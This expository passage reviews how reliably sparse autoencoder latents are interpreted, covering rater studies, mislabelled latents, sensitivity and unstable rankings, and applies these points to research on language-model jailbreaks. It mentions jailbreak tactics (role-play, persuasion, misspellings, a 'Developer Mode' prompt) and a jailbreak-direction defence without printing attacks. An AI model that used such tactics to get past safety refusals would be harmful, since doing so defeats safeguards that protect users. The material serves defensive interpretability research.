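*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a careful version of the usual procedure. Two of the researchers examined 30 random latents from each SAE, excluding those that were almost never active. For each latent, they read the 20 passages on which it was most active and a random selection of weaker examples, and checked which words it made the model more likely to write. They set a high bar for calling a latent interpretable, such as a clear pattern in all 20 passages and throughout the weaker examples.

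By this standard, an average of 80% of the latents in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, with individual layers ranging from 60% to 97%. The sample was only 30 latents per layer, so the 95% confidence interval for a layer at 80% runs from 61% to 92%. The interval accounts for chance in which latents were sampled, but not for mistakes by the raters. The two raters also worked together, so their results don't measure how often independent raters would agree. Kissane and colleagues expect errors in both directions, since raters may be overconfident about a pattern or miss an abstract one.

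Even a real pattern can have more than one explanation. One latent in a small model was active on the second "black" in a passage that had earlier contained "blackboard". Its strongest examples would fit the simple label that the model predicts "board" next. To test this label, Kissane and colleagues wrote a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard and stopped it after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the latent stayed inactive. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, the latent became active. It seems to respond to the repetition of an earlier word pair, but the strongest examples alone wouldn't have settled which explanation was right.

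A latent's strongest examples can also leave out other kinds of text that activate it more weakly. If a latent is active on 2,000 passages, the top 20 are only 1% of them. Suppose an engineer studying the cinema chatbot finds a latent whose 20 strongest examples are all bedtime stories, and labels it "children's fiction". The weaker examples might include a dentist's leaflet for young patients and a grandmother's letter to her grandchild. The latent would then represent talking kindly to children, and if it helped a jailbreak succeed, the engineer would be wrong to attribute that success to fiction.

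Reading some weaker examples reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since weak activations are often hard to interpret. Kissane and colleagues found that many weak activations of the "board" latent didn't match the pattern, though some of these were looser versions of it that their automatic check had missed. They also suggest that a small SAE may have to combine several latents to represent a concept that has no latent of its own.

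### A coffee latent that is active on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested labels that a language model had written for the Llama latents. One latent, labelled "references to coffee", was active on coffee but also on "coffin", because both words contain the token "coff". Another, labelled as being about Morocco, was active on "morsel" and "morals". A reader might easily overlook these errors, since passages about coffee are presumably much more common than passages about coffins.

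Other labels were too narrow or too broad. A latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on exposure in photography. One labelled as drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active after the words "cup of", even when the cup held poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. The most extreme example was a latent labelled as climate change, which was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

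Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between latents. One layer had five latents with labels related to coffee. The researchers wrote a list of ten terms for each label and measured how active all five latents were on each list. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. A language model had given three latents in different layers the same label, yet they responded to different words in the same text.

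These examples don't show how often labels are wrong. Ronge and colleagues chose them to illustrate problems and acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative study. They also found latents that matched their labels well, including one for regret and sadness and one for lists. Still, a researcher who plans to explain a jailbreak using three or four latents should test each label.

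### Latents that miss their own concept

A latent can also be inactive on texts that fit its label perfectly. Reading its strongest examples can't reveal this, because the latent is active on all of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its known examples.

To measure a latent's sensitivity, researchers gave a language model 15 short passages on which the latent was active and had the model write ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages on which the latent is active. The researchers didn't give the model a label for the latent, so a low score can't be the result of a bad label.

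The main analysis covers 2,061 latents from a very large SAE for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 latents whose labels had an automatic score of at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Eight of the latents with scores above 0.9 were active on none. For three of those eight, the reason may be that the new passages began with the words meant to activate the latent.

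The researchers also checked whether the new passages resembled the old ones. Human judges compared new passages with known examples of the latent they were meant to activate. The judges rated 79% of the 62 passages that failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the examples, and 83% of the passages that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the latents rather than from poorly matched passages.

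One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A latent for mathematics might be inactive on algebra because the SAE has a separate latent for algebra. Larger SAEs have more room for specific latents, and their average sensitivity was lower, at 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000.

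Low sensitivity would distort counts in jailbreak research. If 60% of prompts use role-play and a role-play latent is active on only 30% of those, the latent will be active on 18% of all prompts. Low sensitivity could also create a false link between role-play and success. Suppose the latent is active on pirate role-play but not doctor role-play, and prompts with doctors succeed more often. The latent would then be more common among failed jailbreaks, even if role-play as a whole made no difference.

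Tian and colleagues can't say how common this is for tactics, because they had to exclude latents that were rare in ordinary text and latents that became inactive when they cut a passage down to about 20 tokens. A latent for role-play could be excluded for both reasons, since a jailbreak prompt may assign the role hundreds of tokens before the request. In the largest SAEs, they excluded 79% of the latents they evaluated.

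### When scores and experts disagree

Kim and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgement on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Three language models wrote labels for each latent, and three automatic tests scored every label. Experts then sorted the latents into five categories: the label was good, the label missed a pattern in the wording, the label missed the context, the latent was noisy (its examples had nothing in common), or two latents had split one concept arbitrarily.

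One of the researchers labelled 233 of the latents as a reference, with help from a language model. A method that used only scores identified 10% of the latents labelled noisy and accepted 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified between 67% and 87%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a latent stands for anything in particular.

The experts' estimates that 45% to 51% of all latents are well explained are rough at best. Each expert personally gave a final category to only about 100 latents, and a simple classifier extended their decisions to the other 16,000 or so. The classifier's labels matched the reference much less well than the experts' own, with macro-F1 scores (which weight rare and common categories equally) of 0.23 to 0.29 compared with 0.60 to 0.65. The classifier may have done better on other latents, because the 233 included many hard cases.

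A reader may also call a latent noisy because they missed a pattern in its examples. One expert read the language models' suggestion that a latent was about something "missing" and at first found little sign of this in the examples, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. The same expert, who read the suggestions before the examples, reversed two other judgements in the same way. The two experts who read the examples first showed no such effect. Kim and colleagues recommend that software show the examples before any suggested label.

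Some failures are visible only when a reader compares two latents. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Both had reasonable labels, but a researcher who read only the first latent would assume that it covered all words beginning with "sta".

### Rankings that put unstable latents first

Researchers with little time often read the most important latents first. A common way to measure importance is to remove a latent's contribution from the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) show that in some models this ranking favours latents that another training run wouldn't reproduce.

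Researchers trained several SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, with different random starting values. They counted a latent as matched if another SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The cause is massive activations, a few extremely large values that some models produce on certain tokens. In GPT-2, they make about 97% of the variation in the activations lie along one direction. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction, but it can do so in many ways. Suppose the activation is $(12,0,0)$. Two training runs might reconstruct it as

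$$(6,8,0)+(6,-8,0)=(12,0,0)$$

$$(6,0,8)+(6,0,-8)=(12,0,0)$$

Both runs are exact, but a vector from the first has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either vector from the second. In the first run, the 8 and the −8 in the second coordinate cancel. If a researcher removes one of the two latents, the other leaves a large error in that coordinate, and the model's predictions get much worse. The removed latent looks important because the cancellation depends on it. The concept a reader sees in its examples may therefore have little to do with its rank.

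The problem was severe in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, milder in Llama 3.1 8B, and absent in the two Gemma 2 models. Delisle and Tan fixed it by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. With this change, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents had matches in the affected models.

These results show why a researcher should repeat a ranking on a second SAE before spending hours interpreting the top-ranked latents. They don't directly undermine the jailbreak studies, because CC-Delta and LOCA rank latents in other ways and both studies relied mainly on Llama and Gemma models.

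### Would meaningless directions look meaningful?

Kissane and colleagues' figure of 80% has no comparison group. A reader who is good at finding patterns will find some in meaningless latents too, so a random baseline would make the figure easier to interpret. A researcher could mix the latents with random directions, hide which are which, and ask raters to judge them all. If the raters found a clear pattern in 70% of the random directions, finding one in 80% of the latents would be unimpressive.

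Every direction, even a random one, has 20 passages that lie furthest along it. Those passages may well resemble one another, because passages with similar content tend to have similar activations. The resemblance would show that the model groups similar texts together, not that the SAE had found a concept the model uses.

Researchers who interpret a direction through words face the same issue. For a defence called *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) computed a direction much like Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors, but from randomly paired jailbreak and plain harmful prompts. They called it the "jailbreak concept". To interpret it, they multiplied the direction $\mathbf{v}$ by the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that the model uses to turn activations into predictions of the next token:

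$$\text{scores}=\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{v}$$

The researchers score each token in the vocabulary and read the highest-scoring ones. They report that words such as "sure" and "yes" often fit the jailbreak concept, and conclude that jailbreaks introduce a concept that makes the model more likely to comply.

Any direction produces a list of top tokens, so a comparison with random directions would help here too. "Sure" is suggestive, but models often begin a reply with it when they comply, so the direction might reflect compliance itself more than whatever caused it. Even if the top tokens were unrelated word fragments, the direction could still affect refusal through later layers without favouring any particular word.

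Zhang and colleagues report that their defence reduced average attack success from 61% to 2% across nine attacks and five models. The defence strengthens a direction for harmful content and weakens the jailbreak direction. This is evidence that changing the two directions together affects compliance, but that evidence does not depend on the names given to the directions.

### Checking tactic labels against the prompts

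Automatic labels for prompts need the same kind of check. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) had language models write attacks from the point of view of different people, such as a doctor or a student. In the main experiments, each attack used six personas, each assigned two strategies from a list of twelve that included role-play, persuasion and misspellings. The system records the assigned strategies with every prompt.

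These records show what the attacking model was told to do, which may differ from what it wrote. A model told to pose as a doctor and misspell words might leave out the misspellings. A cataloguer could instead have a classifier label the finished text, but if hundreds of prompts open with a phrase such as "As a doctor", the classifier might wrongly label them all as role-play. Under the scheme from Rome, a user who claims to be a doctor is using persuasion, while a user who tells the chatbot to act as one is using impersonation.

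A person would probably notice this error after reading a few dozen prompts, because it is common and the same phrase would keep coming up. An error that affected only one prompt in 200 would be as easy to miss as a rare tactic.

Morasso and colleagues compared their automatic evaluator's judgements with one human annotator's on a subset of responses and found a kappa of 0.65. This measures agreement on whether attacks had succeeded, not on which strategies the prompts used.

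### What other tests add to reading

Automated scoring lets researchers check every label. In one common test, they give a language model a latent's label and a mixture of passages, and the model predicts which ones activate the latent. This improves on reading the strongest examples because the mixture includes passages on which the latent is inactive. But these inactive passages are usually random, which makes the test too easy.

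Suppose a tester uses 20 active and 20 inactive passages for a latent labelled "references to coffee". Nineteen of the active passages are about coffee and one is about a coffin. A scorer that follows the label will score 39 out of 40, missing only the passage about the coffin. A label that is too broad can score equally well. "References to drinks" would probably get a high score even if the latent responded only to espresso, because inactive passages chosen at random rarely mention any drink. The tester would learn more from inactive passages about tea and wine.

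Held-out prediction guards against a different mistake, in which a reader invents an explanation that fits only the 20 examples they read. The researcher writes the label from some passages and uses it to predict how active the latent will be on others. Similarly, for a tactic catalogue, one person can write the definitions from one batch of prompts and another can apply them to a new batch. A label or definition that describes a coincidence in the first batch should then fail on the second. But if both batches come from the same source, they will probably have the same gaps, so passages that mention coffins, for example, will be as rare in the second batch as in the first.

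Researchers can generate texts instead of waiting for a rare case to appear. Tian and colleagues used generated texts to find cases where a latent should have been active but wasn't. Their method stays close to the known examples, though, so it is unlikely to reveal an unexpected use such as "coffin". To find unexpected uses, someone has to think of near misses and write them, as Kissane and colleagues did with the chalkboard. One of Kim's experts asked for a box in which to type a sentence and see whether the latent activates. For a role-play latent, useful near misses might include a theatre review, a job advertisement for an actor and a harmless request to speak like a pirate.

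Intervention is the only one of these tests that shows whether a latent or a tactic has an effect. It can also expose a wrong label. Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "references to coffee" latent while Llama completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote about a coffin, but with the latent suppressed it used other words instead, such as "casket".

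The choice of prompt mattered. If the researchers had tried only a sentence about breakfast, the model would presumably have stopped mentioning coffee, which would have seemed to confirm the label. The strength of the change matters too. When they slightly strengthened a latent labelled as being about tennis, the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer. The model wrote about tennis only after they doubled the setting.

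Researchers can also know a latent's effect without knowing what it represents. LOCA's changes restored refusal in the "Developer Mode" example, but Kumar and Ahuja couldn't say what some of the latents at layer 3 represented. To connect a latent to a tactic, researchers would need to test both what activates the latent and what it does. They would still have to read some of the answers to check that the model was refusing rather than producing nonsense.
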